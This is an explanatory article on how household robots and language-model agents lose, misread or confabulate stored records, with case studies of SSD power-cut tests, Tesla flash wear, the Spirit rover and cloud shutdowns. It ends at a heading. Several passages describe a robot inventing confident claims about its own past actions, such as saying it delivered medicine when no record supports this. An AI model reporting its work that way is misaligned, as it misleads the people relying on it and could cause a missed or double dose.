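# Memory loss and confabulation in household robots and language agents

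## What a household robot stores, and how its memory can fail

A household robot works largely from saved information. A robot vacuum cleaner steers by a map made on earlier runs, and newer machines that take spoken requests also save photographs, logs and written notes. Language agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions and uses tools over many steps, also depend on saved information, and some of the newest household robots are language agents with a body. Stored state is everything a machine saves for later use. A record is one saved item about the world or the machine's own actions, such as a photograph of a shelf or a line in a log.

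Stored state can be lost, go out of date or be inaccessible. Any of these failures can leave a gap, meaning a past event or fact for which the robot has no usable record. A language model can produce a fluent sentence with or without a supporting record, so a robot with a gap may confabulate, which means giving a confident answer that nothing in its store supports.

A person might ask a household robot, "Where is my medicine, and did you bring it to me this morning?" If the robot has no record of where the medicine is, it can still go and look. But it can't go back and observe the delivery, and a missing tablet is weak evidence that one happened, since the person may have taken it from the drawer without help. The person could take a double dose if the robot wrongly says it didn't bring the medicine, or miss a dose if it wrongly says it did.

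*What Should Embodied Agents Remember?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a coding agent can often recover a lost fact by inspecting its files again, while a robot may have to cross several rooms and open containers. If somebody has since moved the objects, the robot may be unable to recover their earlier arrangement.

### Stores in a vacuum cleaner

An answer to the question about the medicine could be stored in eight places. An ordinary mapping vacuum cleaner, which needs no language model, has five of them: working memory, flash memory, a map, an event log and a server run by the manufacturer.

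Such a cleaner contains a small general-purpose computer. Giese (2021), in *Smart Home Security & Privacy*, lists a quad-core processor and 512 megabytes of working memory for one vacuum robot. Working memory holds what the programs are using, such as the latest laser scan and the route for the next few metres. It keeps its contents only while it has power, so a flat battery or a restart erases them. The cleaner can start again, but it loses anything it had not yet saved to more durable storage.

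Flash memory is more durable. It keeps data without power, but repeated erasing and writing wear it out. A file there lasts until software overwrites it or the chip fails. Flash usually also holds the operating system and settings, so a robot cleaner with a failed chip may not start. The map and the log are typically files on the same chip, so one fault can destroy both.

A map shows walls, obstacles and often the names of rooms. Before the robot can steer by it, software must work out where the robot is on the map, a step engineers call localisation. A robot cleaner that has its map but has lost its position is about as limited as one with no map. It can still bump its way round a floor, but it cannot go to the kitchen on request. The map lasts until the owner or the software replaces it, which may be long after the furniture has moved.

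The log is a dated list of what happened. In *Unleash your smart home devices*, Giese and Wegemer examined an older Xiaomi cleaner that stored log files with the duration and area of its runs, along with maps and the name and password of the home network. The cleaner produced several megabytes of data a day and uploaded data to the cloud. A factory reset restored the system software but did not delete the stored data. Log entries last until the software clears them. A robot that loses its log cleans as well as before, so the loss is easy to miss until somebody asks what the robot did that morning.

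Makers differ over what they keep on their own servers. In *What your robot vacuum knows about you*, the Australian consumer group CHOICE reports that Arlec and Roborock say customers' maps stay on the robot, while other brands send mapping data to a server, especially when the owner wants to view the map in an app. iRobot says that sensitive data used by its phone app go to its cloud and not onto the phone. Records on a server survive if the robot is destroyed, but they last only as long as the company keeps the service running. On October 6, 2025, the German manufacturer Vorwerk announced the immediate shutdown of the cloud platform for its Neato cleaners, about three years before the date it had originally given. According to heise online's *Vorwerk shuts down Neato cloud*, owners lost app control, cleaning schedules and the mapping functions, though the robots themselves still ran in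 manual mode. This dependence on a server is a design choice, and Valetudo's *Cloud replacement for vacuum robots enabling local-only operation* describes software that lets some cleaners work without the maker's server.

### What a language model adds

A robot needs a language model to answer the question about the medicine in words, and the model adds three more memory stores: written notes, the context window and the trained weights.

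Notes are sentences the system saves for later use, such as "pill box on hall shelf, 8.10". They are stored as files in flash memory or on a server, and they last until a program rewrites, shortens or deletes them. A robot without notes must work from raw images and logs, which is slower but sometimes more accurate.

The context window is the text and images that a model can take into account at one time. It holds the instructions, the request, recent camera images and the results of recent actions. Its contents last for one session at most, and in a long session newer material replaces older material. The model can use a saved record only after a program has retrieved it, which means searching the store and copying the results into the window. Wang and colleagues tested a set-up in which the window received at most 20,000 characters of written memory per turn, and the model could make up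 to five retrieval calls before it had to respond.

Weights are the numbers that training produces in a model. They hold general knowledge, such as the fact that people often keep medicine in bathroom cabinets, and they stay the same until the maker or owner installs or trains another version. A day in a particular home normally doesn't change them, so a robot with only its weights can estimate where the medicine is only from where people usually keep it.

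Wang and colleagues measured how much a model can do with such general knowledge alone. Their benchmark has 53 tasks in four simulated indoor environments. A simulated robot first goes through a scripted series of events. The model then receives a request in an empty context window, with no new observations, and has to answer or plan from memory. The model solved 3 tasks with no memory and all 53 when the researchers supplied the relevant facts as text. Each control was run only once, but the gap leaves little doubt that the model was capable of the tasks and failed without memory because it lacked those facts.

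### HomeBody, a humanoid that fetches medicine

In September 2026 a team from Stanford University and Caltech built a robot close to the imaginary one. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that connects GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model from OpenAI, to a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot about 1.3 metres tall. The model chooses skills from a small library (navigate, pick, place, open a drawer, pick from a drawer) and gives each a target, but it does not move the joints itself.

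Before any task, the robot explores the kitchen. The researchers instructed it, "You are a kitchen robot, please explore the space!" and Astra chose the viewpoints. The robot saved video, depth-camera images, its own joint positions and laser scans. Mapping software used them to build a map while tracking the robot's position on it. Astra then used these data to build a digital copy of the kitchen in a simulator.

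Leiphone's *GPT-6 丝滑「上身」宇树 G1，斯坦福把机器人控制链封装成了一套「专属 API」* explains that the robot's memory of the room has two layers. Keyframes, which are images selected from the exploration, show what was visible, and the map records where the robot took each image. The robot needs both because a photograph may show a medicine bottle at the lower right, but the navigation software needs a target such as 4.2 metres ahead and 1.1 metres to the left. Software therefore lines up the robot's live map with the digital kitchen and ties each keyframe to a position in the shared coordinates.

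In one of the two published tasks, a user began a request with "I forgot my medicine, can you get it for me?" No camera could see the medicine at the time. The system located the right drawer from its stored keyframes, and the robot walked there, opened the drawer with its right hand, took out the medicine and handed it over. It then threw away a spoiled carton, as the user had also asked. The team had not trained the system on that kitchen. Its general-purpose model acted on a saved record of the room.

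It is unclear how often the robot would succeed. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf*, the team had shown two tasks in one laboratory kitchen, mostly in accelerated video, and had not yet released its code. A film of a success does not show how many attempts were made. Even a success on a true first attempt is little evidence of the success rate, because a robot that succeeds one time in five still has a one-in-five chance of succeeding on its first attempt. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* warns more generally that a task that looks solved in a demonstration may be brittle in deployment.

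Repeated trials of other systems show less impressive results, though none of them measures HomeBody. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis put nine models in charge of a simulated G1. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of 100 attempts. GPT-6 Astra had a mean score of 46.1 out of 100, with partial credit. The models wrote their own control code and often failed at grasping, so the scores reflect physical control more than memory. The robotics company Figure tested its Helix 2.5 system in 30 unfamiliar homes and claims it completed 56% of whole tasks. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that no independent reviewer has checked this result.

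Many memory failures take time to appear, so a short demonstration is unlikely to catch them. As Huh and colleagues describe them, neither HomeBody task includes a power cut, a pill box moved after the exploration, or months of stored records. Neither asks the robot to report what it did earlier in the day, so the question about this morning's delivery remains untested. Alper Canberk of the company Sunday Robotics told the Florida television station WFTV that continuity makes the difference between a strong demonstration and a useful home robot. He sells such robots and has an interest in making this point, but the untested conditions support it.

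Like the Neato cleaners, HomeBody depends on remote servers. Astra runs on them, and the robot stands still between actions while it waits for a reply. Balance, navigation and arm control run locally, on hardware that includes a laptop with a powerful graphics card. If the connection failed, the robot would stay upright but lose access to Astra, which turns requests into sequences of actions.

### The path of one record

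Suppose the imaginary robot passes a pill box on a shelf in the hall at ten past eight. To answer a question about it correctly at noon, the robot has to get six steps right: noticing, writing, keeping, finding, interpreting and speaking. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer cycle, whose extra steps include checking each record before it enters the store and undoing the effects of a bad one. Across the 435 works it surveys, research concentrates more on accumulating and retrieving stored state than on governing or repairing it.

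To notice a pill box on a shelf, the robot must have its camera pointed at the shelf, and its recognition software must pick out the box. A cereal packet in front of the box is enough to prevent this, leaving the robot with no sighting to store.

When a household robot observes something, a program must choose what to save before anyone has asked a question about it. The saved note might read "several items on hall shelf". Wang and colleagues compared ways of saving the same events, using Gemini 3.7 Flash as the model. With text records alone, the model succeeded on 39% of tasks. Adding written descriptions of the camera images raised this to 56–60%, depending on their length, and saving the images themselves raised it to 70%. Images together with a scene graph, a structured list of objects with their positions and relations, reached 75%. Text records did worse partly because the test's design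 left colour and texture out of them. The model wrote the descriptions while viewing the images, so they could include these details, but they were still less effective than the images themselves. With another model, GLM 5.3 Flash, images without a scene graph did not beat the longest descriptions, so the ranking does not hold for every model.

*Keeping.* The record has to reach durable storage and stay there through restarts, faults and the software's own tidying.

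A robot can fail to find a stored note when a person uses different words from the note. If the note contains "pill box" and the person says "medicine", a search that matches words may return nothing, or it may return last week's note about cough syrup.

The model has to interpret a record without assuming more than it shows. An image from 8:10 shows that a pill box was on the shelf then, but not whose box it was or whether it is still there. Similarly, a log entry for the start of a delivery does not prove that the medicine arrived.

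The last step is *speaking*, which can go wrong even when the previous five steps went well. "At ten past eight it was on the hall shelf" matches the record. "It is on the hall shelf" claims more than the record shows, and nothing in the record supports "yes, I brought it to you." Speaking can also hide an earlier failure, because the robot produces a well-formed sentence whether or not the earlier steps worked.

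### Seven failures to tell apart

Many different faults sound the same to the person questioning the robot, because each leaves it with either no answer or a wrong one. The table groups the faults by what happened to the record and gives a question that identifies each.

| Failure | In the case of the pill box | Identifying question |
|---|---|---|
| Never written | The robot passed the shelf and saved nothing | Did a record of this ever exist? |
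| Destroyed | A storage fault wiped out the note | Did a record exist that the storage can no longer return? |
| Not matched to the room | The note and map are intact, but the robot has the wrong position on the map | Does the place in the record line up with the real place? |
| Thinned out by design | A summary kept "tidied hall" and dropped the pill box | Did the software itself delete or shorten the record? |
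| Kept but not found | The note exists, and the search missed it | Does the record turn up when a person looks through the store? |
| Out of date | Somebody moved the box at nine | Was the record true when written, and is it true now? |
| Invented | The robot names a shelf that appears in no record | Which record supports this answer? |

Different memory failures need very different remedies. A better memory chip doesn't help a robot that searches for the wrong word, and a perfect search makes the robot more likely to trust an outdated note. Ding and colleagues observe that an outdated record can override a new observation because nothing marks the record as expired.

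Unlike the other six, invention is a fault in the answer, though it often accompanies a fault in the store. Suppose the robot says, "Yes, I brought it to you at eight." An engineer would first look for a record of the delivery. If there is none, the answer is an invention, even if it is true, and the engineer still has to find out why the record is missing. An unreadable stretch in the log around eight o'clock points to damage. A single line reading "morning tasks done" points to a summary that dropped the detail. An otherwise normal log with no mention of a delivery is the hardest to interpret, because the robot may have delivered the medicine without logging it or may never have delivered it. The robot can take a missing entry as grounds for answering "no" only if the software reliably logs every delivery and the log is complete.

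## Data lost in storage: worn flash, power cuts and file system faults

A household robot can lose a record at the moment of saving it, or years later when its flash memory wears out. A fault in the file system, the software that tracks where each file is stored, can make every record inaccessible at once. If the maker keeps the records on its own server, the robot loses them when the maker shuts the server down. Engineers have protections against all these faults, but each covers only certain kinds of damage.

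The most detailed evidence comes from computer drives, cars and a Mars rover. They store data in flash memory, as household robots do, so a robot can suffer the same faults. The evidence is much less useful for estimating how often robots suffer them, because a robot writes data in a different pattern from a drive under test.

### How a note reaches flash memory

Suppose the robot sees the pill box and saves the note "pill box on hall shelf, 8.10". Its program passes the note to the operating system, which normally places it in working memory and immediately reports that the write has succeeded. The operating system copies the note to flash some seconds later, because sending many small changes together is faster. If the program crashes during that delay, the operating system still has the note, but a power failure erases it. A program that can't accept this risk issues a flush, a command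 to move the data into flash before the program continues.

Saving one sentence takes several writes, because the file system also has to update the file's length, its list of storage blocks and the directory entry with its name. The power can fail between any two of these steps.

A small processor inside the flash device, called the controller, receives the data. Many drives have their own temporary memory. According to Tom's Hardware's *Some Consumer NVMe SSDs Reportedly More Prone To Data Loss*, this memory holds data on its way to flash, along with the table that shows where everything on the drive is. It also needs power, so a flush has to empty it too.

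Flash stores bits as electric charge in cells, and the controller cannot change just a few cells at a time. In *Reliability Analysis of SSDs Under Power Fault*, Zheng, Tucek and colleagues (2016) describe how a controller typically writes whole pages of 4 kilobytes and erases whole blocks of 0.25 to 2 megabytes. To change one line of a note, the controller writes an updated copy of the page to an empty location. It then updates its mapping table to point the file's address to the new page, and marks the old page as invalid. The old page keeps its contents until the controller erases its block.

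### What a power cut can leave behind

A household robot runs on a battery, so it keeps running during a mains power cut. It loses power when the battery runs flat, when somebody pulls the battery out, or when an electrical fault interrupts the supply. Software can monitor the charge and shut down cleanly before the battery is empty, but the other two happen without warning.

Zheng and colleagues cut the power to 17 solid-state drives (SSDs) more than 3,000 times in total. The drives came from six vendors and dated from 2009 to 2012. Several programs wrote to random places on a drive while a purpose-built circuit switched it off at a random moment. After the restart, checking software compared the drive's contents with what the programs had written. Fourteen of the 17 drives lost or damaged data that should have survived.

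Three of the drives, including the two most expensive in the test, left half-written blocks, 72 in 441 power cuts. In one pattern, the first 3,584 bytes of a 4-kilobyte block were new and the last 512 were old. The new part was always a multiple of 512 bytes, so a one-line note would probably be written either whole or not at all. A longer file, such as a map or a list of objects in a room, could begin with this morning's version and end with last week's.

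A power cut can also leave the mapping table pointing to old data. The new page may already be in flash when the power fails, but if the controller has not yet marked it as valid, the address still leads to the old page after the restart. If the controller has marked the new page as valid but not yet marked the old one as invalid, it finds two valid pages for one address after the restart and may keep the wrong one. Zheng and colleagues offer both sequences only as possible explanations, because manufacturers keep their controller software secret. In a robot, yesterday's note about the pill box would reappear intact, with no sign that a newer one had existed.

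Dropped or misordered writes were the most common fault, affecting nine of the 17 drives. The test software requested a flush with every write and received confirmation, but some of the data were missing after the restart. One drive averaged 991 such errors per power cut.

The operating system, not the drives, caused many of these errors. The researchers saw far fewer under a later version of Linux, and traced the difference to a fix in how it flushed a drive's cache. With the fix, the drive that had 991 errors per power cut had none. Another drive went from errors in every cut to errors in 4% of cuts, while two others still had errors in about a third.

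Some power cuts damaged much more than the data being written at the time. After eight cuts, one drive could no longer return 72.6 gigabytes, or 30.5% of its contents, probably because a cut had corrupted the controller's tables. Another drive stopped responding after 136 cuts. An interrupted write can also damage older data, because many chips store bits from two different pages in the same cell. A robot that loses power while saving a note about a pill box might therefore lose its map too.

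In 2022 Russ Bishop, a programmer at Apple, informally tested newer consumer drives by writing data to each one, flushing it, waiting for the confirmation and then pulling the cable. According to Neowin's *Your SSD can lose data on power outage even after proper flushing*, two of the eight drives lost the data. The test is too small to give a failure rate, but it shows that the fault persisted in drives newer than those Zheng and colleagues tested. Tom's Hardware called the losses not entirely unexpected, since consumer drives lack the capacitors that keep more expensive ones running for a moment after a power cut. A reader replied beneath the article that the technical standard for these drives requires data to be in permanent storage once a flush is complete. The reader's argument is stronger, because capacitors protect data that no program has flushed yet, and a drive should not need them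 for data whose flush it has already confirmed.

These tests put drives under constant load, whereas a robot may save a note once a minute and spend hardly any time in the middle of a write. The robot is probably more likely to lose a note that is still in working memory, waiting to be copied to flash. If the robot saved one note a minute and the operating system held each one for 30 seconds before copying it, about half of all power cuts at random moments would lose the latest note, even though no part had malfunctioned.

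### Protecting a file against interruption

A checksum is a number that software calculates from a file's contents and saves with them. After a restart, the software repeats the calculation, and a different result means the contents have changed. This detects a half-written block, but it doesn't detect a complete block in the wrong place or an old version of a note that reappears intact, because the old contents still match the old checksum. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave every test block a time and a location as well as a checksum, although they never found a block in the wrong place.

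A robot could number its notes in a similar way. If notes 411 and 413 exist but 412 does not, the robot can tell that a record has been lost. Numbering can't reveal the loss of the most recent note, though, because a list that ends at 412 looks complete whether or not there was ever a 413. Power cuts put that note at particular risk, since all the half-written blocks in the experiment were the last ones committed before the cut. The robot would need a separate counter, stored elsewhere, to detect the loss, and neither numbers nor checksums can recover the text.

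File systems commonly keep a journal. Before changing the directory or the list of blocks, the file system writes a description of the change in a reserved area, and after a power cut it finishes or discards any incomplete changes recorded there. Many journals don't cover the contents of files, so a file can have the correct name and length but the wrong text inside. A journal also relies on the drive to keep confirmed writes and preserve their order. On some drives in the experiment, a later write survived when an earlier one was lost, and a journal on such a drive might record a change as finished when part of it is missing. Controllers may also keep their own journals. According to Tom's Hardware, Samsung uses one inside its drives.

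Programmers often use write-then-rename for files that the robot replaces whole, such as maps. The program writes the new map under a temporary name, flushes it to flash and then renames it to replace the old one. The file system renames the file in a single step, so after a power cut the robot should find either the complete old map or the complete new one. If the programmer forgets the flush, the new name may reach flash before the contents do, and an empty file may replace a good map. Even when the method works, the robot may restart with the older map and lose whatever it had learned since.

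A second copy helps if the damage is confined to one place. Two copies on one chip are lost together when the chip fails, and a program with a bug can write the same error into both.

A capacitor can also protect data by storing enough charge for the controller to finish its work after the power stops. Five of the 17 drives had some protection of this kind, including the only three SSDs that passed every test. The other two protected drives failed, one with half-written blocks and random errors and the other with missing writes. So the protection seems to help, but listing it on a data sheet doesn't prove that it works. The review *On Fault Tolerance of Data Storage Systems* (2025), which describes power-cut testing on a rig of this design, credits such findings with raising interest in power-loss protection. A robot's designer can reserve the last part of its battery charge for saving files,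 but this doesn't help when somebody pulls the battery out.

### Flash that wears out

Every time a controller erases a cell, a few electrons may stick in the insulating layer around it. They build up, and after thousands or tens of thousands of erase cycles the cell no longer stores data reliably. The controller spreads writes and erases across the chip so that no block wears out long before the others.

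An 8-gigabyte flash chip rated for 3,000 erase cycles can absorb 8 × 3,000 = 24,000 gigabytes of writes, or 24 terabytes, if the controller spreads the wear evenly. At 10 gigabytes a day, the chip might last 2,400 days, or about 6.6 years.

The 10 gigabytes must include the controller's own rewriting, which can exceed the amount of data the robot saves. Changing 512 bytes means writing a full 4-kilobyte page, eight times as much, and the controller writes more when it moves valid pages out of a block before erasing it. The calculation also depends on the controller spreading writes evenly across the flash. If seven of the eight gigabytes held software and maps that never changed, and the controller left them where they were, all the wear would fall on the remaining gigabyte, which would reach its limit after 300 days.

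The older Xiaomi cleaner that Giese and Wegemer examined produced several megabytes of data a day. At five megabytes a day, the chip in the earlier calculation would last more than a thousand years, even if the controller wrote ten times that amount. Wear matters much more for a robot that saves video or constantly updates a detailed map.

The best public case of worn flash is in certain Tesla Model S and Model X cars, built up to early 2018 with an 8-gigabyte flash device behind the central touchscreen. The American road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2021), asked Tesla to recall the cars in a letter dated January 13, 2021. The device was rated for about 3,000 cycles and used about 1.4 a day, so it would last five to six years. When it wore out, the screen went black. The driver lost the reversing camera and the controls for clearing the windscreen, and possibly the audible signals for the indicators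 and driver assistance. The reversing camera failed even though it needs no record of the past, because its picture depended on a computer that could not run without its storage.

As of July 2020, between 14.2% and 17.3% of the units in Model S cars from the 2012 to 2015 model years had failed, compared with 1.9% to 4.1% in cars from the 2016 to 2018 model years. NHTSA attributed the difference mainly to time in service. Tesla confirmed that every unit would eventually fail, and its statistical model projected that replacements would peak in early 2022 and continue until 2028.

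NHTSA and Tesla agreed on the arithmetic but not on whether it amounted to a defect. In its letter, NHTSA noted that the average car on American roads is about 12 years old and argued that five or six years is too short a life for a part that safety functions depend on. Two weeks later, Tesla replied in its *Response to Recall Request Letter* (2021) that flash memory naturally wears out, as brakes and tyres do, and that the law does not treat an expected replacement as a defect. The comparison with brakes is fair only if the owner learns of the wear in time. A driver can often hear or feel a worn brake but not worn flash, and Tesla added a warning message only in 2020.

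Tesla agreed to a recall while denying there was a defect. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2021) covers 134,951 cars and offers a free 64-gigabyte replacement device. If the new device also lasted 3,000 cycles, it could absorb eight times as much data before wearing out, which would take about 47 years at the old rate of use. NHTSA closed its investigation in 2024, and its *ODI Resume* (2024) counts 15,949 incidents and no crashes or injuries.

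Monitoring protects against wear better than against most other storage faults, because wear is gradual and the controller can measure it. Tesla's cars logged the wear on their flash and sent the figures to the company, which planned to repair the most worn cars first. In most cars with the newer software, an on-screen warning appears one to six months before the flash wears out. Monitoring cannot predict a power cut or a sudden failure, and it doesn't help an owner who ignores the warning.

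Tesla also changed what happens after the memory chip wears out. In cars with the update, the reversing camera keeps working. Because the car can no longer save the driver's settings, it sets the heating to 22 degrees Celsius and starts clearing the windscreen automatically on each new drive. A home robot could likewise use safe default settings for speed and grip that don't depend on the worn chip, though it would still have no record of what happened earlier that day.

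### The Spirit rover in January 2004

NASA's rover Spirit landed on Mars in early January 2004 and stopped communicating normally on January 21. Its flash memory still worked and contained its files. Reeves and Neilson, in *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*, trace the fault to the file system, which needed more working memory than the computer had free.

Each time Spirit's computer started, its commercial file system copied all the directories in flash into working memory. When the rover deleted a file, the software changed the first letter of its name to a special marker and left the entry in the directory. This freed the file's space in flash, but the copy in working memory still included the entry. The size of that copy therefore depended on the largest number of files that each directory had ever held. Spirit had accumulated hundreds of files on its seven-month flight, and the team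 kept creating more after it landed on Mars.

Two wrong settings made this dangerous. The first let the file system take more memory when it used up the 256 kilobytes it started with for its picture. It took this memory, 256 kilobytes at a time, from a reserve that other software also used. This setting should have been off, and nobody had set an upper limit. The reserve normally had a little over 4 megabytes free, and the file system used it up. When a request for memory then failed, the second setting made the software suspend the task that had made the request, without any message. It should have abandoned the file operation and reported an error.

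On January 21, Spirit was calibrating a mirror in one of its instruments and created many files of data on the mirror's motion. A request for memory failed and a task stopped. A health monitor that constantly checked for suspended tasks found it and reset the computer. A restart fixes many faults by clearing working memory, but here the restarted software read the same directories from flash, rebuilt its record of them in working memory and used up the reserved memory again. The next attempt to create a file suspended a task, and the monitor reset the computer again.

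The software waited 15 minutes before some resets and an hour before others to give engineers on Earth time to intervene. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Rover Has Spirit but Not Enough Memory*, the computer restarted more than 130 times before the engineers regained control.

The suspended task had also locked the file system and never released the lock. Other programs could not read saved data, so Spirit sent none of its recordings to Earth, and in one session it transmitted the same packet over and over. The shutdown program waited for the lock with no time limit, so the rover stayed awake at night and drained its batteries until a separate protective circuit disconnected them. Each reset also erased the software's record of the main antenna's position, which was kept only in working memory, so the rover couldn't point the antenna at Earth without a new calibration.

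When Spirit's signal dropped out on the morning of January 21, the team first blamed bad weather at the ground station in Canberra, then considered a badly pointed antenna, faulty radio hardware, overheating and low power. On the third Martian day of the fault, telemetry showed the long series of resets. Spirit carried more than one copy of its flight software and loaded them in turn, but the resets continued whichever copy was running, which made a corrupted program unlikely. The duplicate copies didn't help because they all had the same wrong settings and read the same directories.

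The team regained control with a command that the engineers called crippled mode. Hardware handled the command, so it worked even while the software was failing. It set a few bits that made the software skip the flash file system during start-up and create an empty one in working memory under the same name. An empty file system has no old directories and needs only a small picture, so the computer finished starting and the other programs ran normally. The substitute was a tenth of the size of the one in flash. Its contents and the command bits were lost whenever the power went off, so the engineers had to send the command again every morning.

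Over the following days, the team examined the flash memory and began sending files from it to Earth, including telemetry recorded on the day of the first fault. The team then deleted many obsolete files from the flight. It had to delete their directories too, because deleting the files alone would have freed no working memory. Spirit then started normally and kept running.

But the failed operations and resets had corrupted some of the remaining data, so the team decided to erase the whole flash memory and build a new file system. The team copied the flight software into working memory as a backup, then erased the flash in small portions, checking after each one that both stored copies of the software were intact. Data that had not reached Earth by then were lost. Spirit resumed normal scientific work 15 Martian days after the fault began.

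There were warning signs before the landing. Data from one ground test showed free memory shrinking, but nobody analysed them. During the flight, the rover reported its free memory in a format that the usual analysis tools could not read, and only a few members of the software team knew the figures existed. Some developers knew the file system could take extra memory and had planned to study how much it used before fixing the settings. The schedule was tight, no test had failed, and they never finished the study.

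NASA's summary, *MER Spirit Flash Memory Anomaly* (2004), names the wrong settings as the cause, whereas Reeves and Neilson call the treatment of deleted files the root cause and the settings aggravating errors. The difference matters for the repair because, if only the settings had been corrected, the file system would eventually have used up its own small memory allowance and refused to create new files. Spirit would probably have kept running, but it might have failed to save new data. Removing the deleted entries would have kept memory use in line with the number of files actually present, and the shortage would have come much later or never.

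The team sent Spirit new software in April 2004. It removed the entries of deleted files at each start and entered crippled mode automatically after repeated resets. The shutdown program no longer waited forever for the file system. The engineers considered a cap on the file system's memory the correct design, but they decided against it because it might have exposed other untested behaviour and would have taken a long time to test. Instead, they required operators to stop all activities when free memory fell to 800 kilobytes.

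A household robot that crashes whenever it reads a damaged map at start-up would go through a similar loop. A mode that ignores all saved files would end the loop, but the robot would then be running without its records. On Spirit, the empty file system had the same name as the full one, and the other programs worked with it as usual. That made recovery easy, but it would be risky in a robot that answers questions. A search for this morning's delivery would find an empty log, and the language model could not detect that a full log was still in flash. The start-up software would have to report that it had not read the saved files.

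### Data that Spirit never recorded

Spirit developed a different memory fault five years later. *Team Continues Analyzing Spirit Computer Reboots and Amnesia Events* (2009), from JPL, the NASA laboratory that ran the rover, reports that Spirit failed to record data in flash three times in ten days in April 2009, after an earlier failure on January 25. It calls these failures "amnesia events". The computer also restarted unexpectedly several times in the same period, but the engineers had not established a causal link between the restarts and the missing data.

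In 2004 the rover's data were in flash but its software couldn't access them, so engineers could recover at least some of them with the right commands. In 2009 the data had never been written to flash, so they were permanently lost when the power went off. A home robot would give its owner the same answer in both cases, but an engineer who read the chip directly would find the missing log only in the first.

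As a fallback, JPL considered running Spirit without flash. The rover's 128 megabytes of working memory could hold the data if it stayed awake until its next transmission to Earth. Similarly, a home robot could send each important entry to a second device within seconds, so that little data would be lost if a write to its own flash failed. Reading each entry back after writing it would also help. This can reveal a failed write, but only if the data come from flash and not from a copy still in working memory.

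### Records on the maker's server

Records kept on the maker's server are safe from a worn chip or a power cut in the robot, but they can be lost if the company fails. Embodied sold Moxie, a small talking robot for children. According to Inc. Russia, Moxie remembered a child's interests and took earlier conversations into account. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) reported in December that Embodied was closing and expected all its robots to stop working, probably within days.

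Embodied's *Closing FAQs* told parents that a funding round had collapsed and that none of Moxie's features would work without the company's servers. The company would delete all personal data when it dissolved, or transfer the data to the new owner if a buyer appeared. Embodied also noted that its terms of service let it end the service without notice. The closure therefore threatened both the robot's ability to talk and whatever the company held about earlier conversations.

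The FAQ also said that nobody could replicate the cloud services locally, but Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* later offered software that lets owners run a substitute server at home. The robot first had to download an update from Embodied, which planned to close its servers by January 30 at the latest. Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?* confirms that they closed on January 30, 2025, and that OpenMoxie works only on robots with the update. A Moxie left unused that month would have missed it. Inc. Russia reports that a new owner put Moxie back on the market in 2025, but later closed too and advised customers to delete their data and move to OpenMoxie.

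Not every company failure has this result. Neato stopped operating in May 2023, but its parent Vorwerk kept the servers running for more than two years before shutting them down in October 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *What happens to your smart home devices when the company vanishes?* (2026). When iRobot filed for bankruptcy protection, it arranged a sale to its main manufacturer and said that it anticipated no disruption to its app, according to Thubron's *Roomba maker iRobot files for bankruptcy after 35 years*. When Anki, the maker of the small robots Cozmo and Vector, shut down, Ackerman asked the company what would happen to the servers that kept them working, but had received no answer when he published *Consumer Robotics Company Anki Abruptly Shuts Down*.

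Owners can protect themselves by choosing a robot that works without the maker's server and by keeping their own copy of its records. They usually have to arrange both before the server closes. When Belkin ended the cloud service for many of its WeMo plugs and switches in January 2026, some devices continued to work locally, but only if their owners had already connected them to Apple's home system. A substitute server can restore a robot's speech, but it can draw on old conversations only if somebody saved them first. A backup also lacks anything recorded since the last copy. If the robot copies its log at midnight and its chip fails at noon, the backup contains nothing about medicine delivered at eight that morning.

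## Saved maps that no longer fit the room

A robot vacuum can have an undamaged map in flash memory and still fail to find the kitchen. Localisation can fail after somebody carries the robot to another room or rearranges the furniture. This can look like a storage fault to the owner, because the robot may start mapping the home again as if it had never been there.

A wrong position estimate can also do lasting damage to the map. Many robots keep updating their maps while they clean, so a robot with a wrong estimate adds walls in the wrong places. On the next run, it has to locate itself on a less accurate map.

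### How a robot draws a map and finds itself on it

On its first run, the robot has an empty map and treats its starting point, usually the charging dock, as a known position. Sensors count the turns of the wheels, and the software uses the counts to calculate how far the robot has moved and turned, a method called dead reckoning. *Mapping Stasis for Mobile Cleaning Robot* (2025), a US patent application, describes a chain of saved positions, each calculated from the one before it and the distance travelled since. An early error therefore carries through to every later position. If the calculated heading is 5 degrees off, the calculated position is 35 centimetres off after 4 metres.

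Other sensors correct the drift. Neato Robotics' patent *Method and apparatus for simultaneous localization and mapping of mobile robot environment* describes a map for laser-equipped robots that divides the floor into a grid of cells. Each cell holds a number from 0 (empty) to 254 (occupied), starting at 127. When the laser measures a wall 2 metres away, the software raises the number in the cell at that distance. It lowers the numbers in the cells between the robot and the wall, because the beam passed through them. Repeated measurements push each number towards one end of the scale.

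The software needs the robot's position to know which cell is 2 metres ahead, and it needs the map to correct the position. It therefore estimates both together, a method called simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM. In the patent, the software does this with particles, each a guess at the robot's position and heading. It moves every particle by the distance measured at the wheels, with small random changes. For each particle, it then compares the latest laser readings with the walls a robot there should detect. It gives a high weight to particles that match well and draws the next set mostly from those.

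Some cleaners use a camera instead of a laser. *Lifelong update of semantic maps in dynamic environments* (Narayana, Kolling and colleagues, 2020) describes iRobot cleaners that track visual landmarks and detect obstacles with a bump sensor. Each cleaner's map consists of many small grids, and iRobot's *Adaptive mapping with spatial summaries of sensor data* explains that the software adjusts the positions of these grids as its estimates of the landmarks improve. A wall can therefore shift slightly on the map between runs.

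At the start of a later run, the robot loads its saved map and must find its position on it again, which is called relocalisation. This is easy when the robot starts from a dock that hasn't moved, since the software only has to correct small errors. It is much harder after somebody has picked the robot up and put it down elsewhere, which engineers call the kidnapped robot problem. The wheels didn't turn on the way, so dead reckoning still gives the old position.

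### Two similar bedrooms

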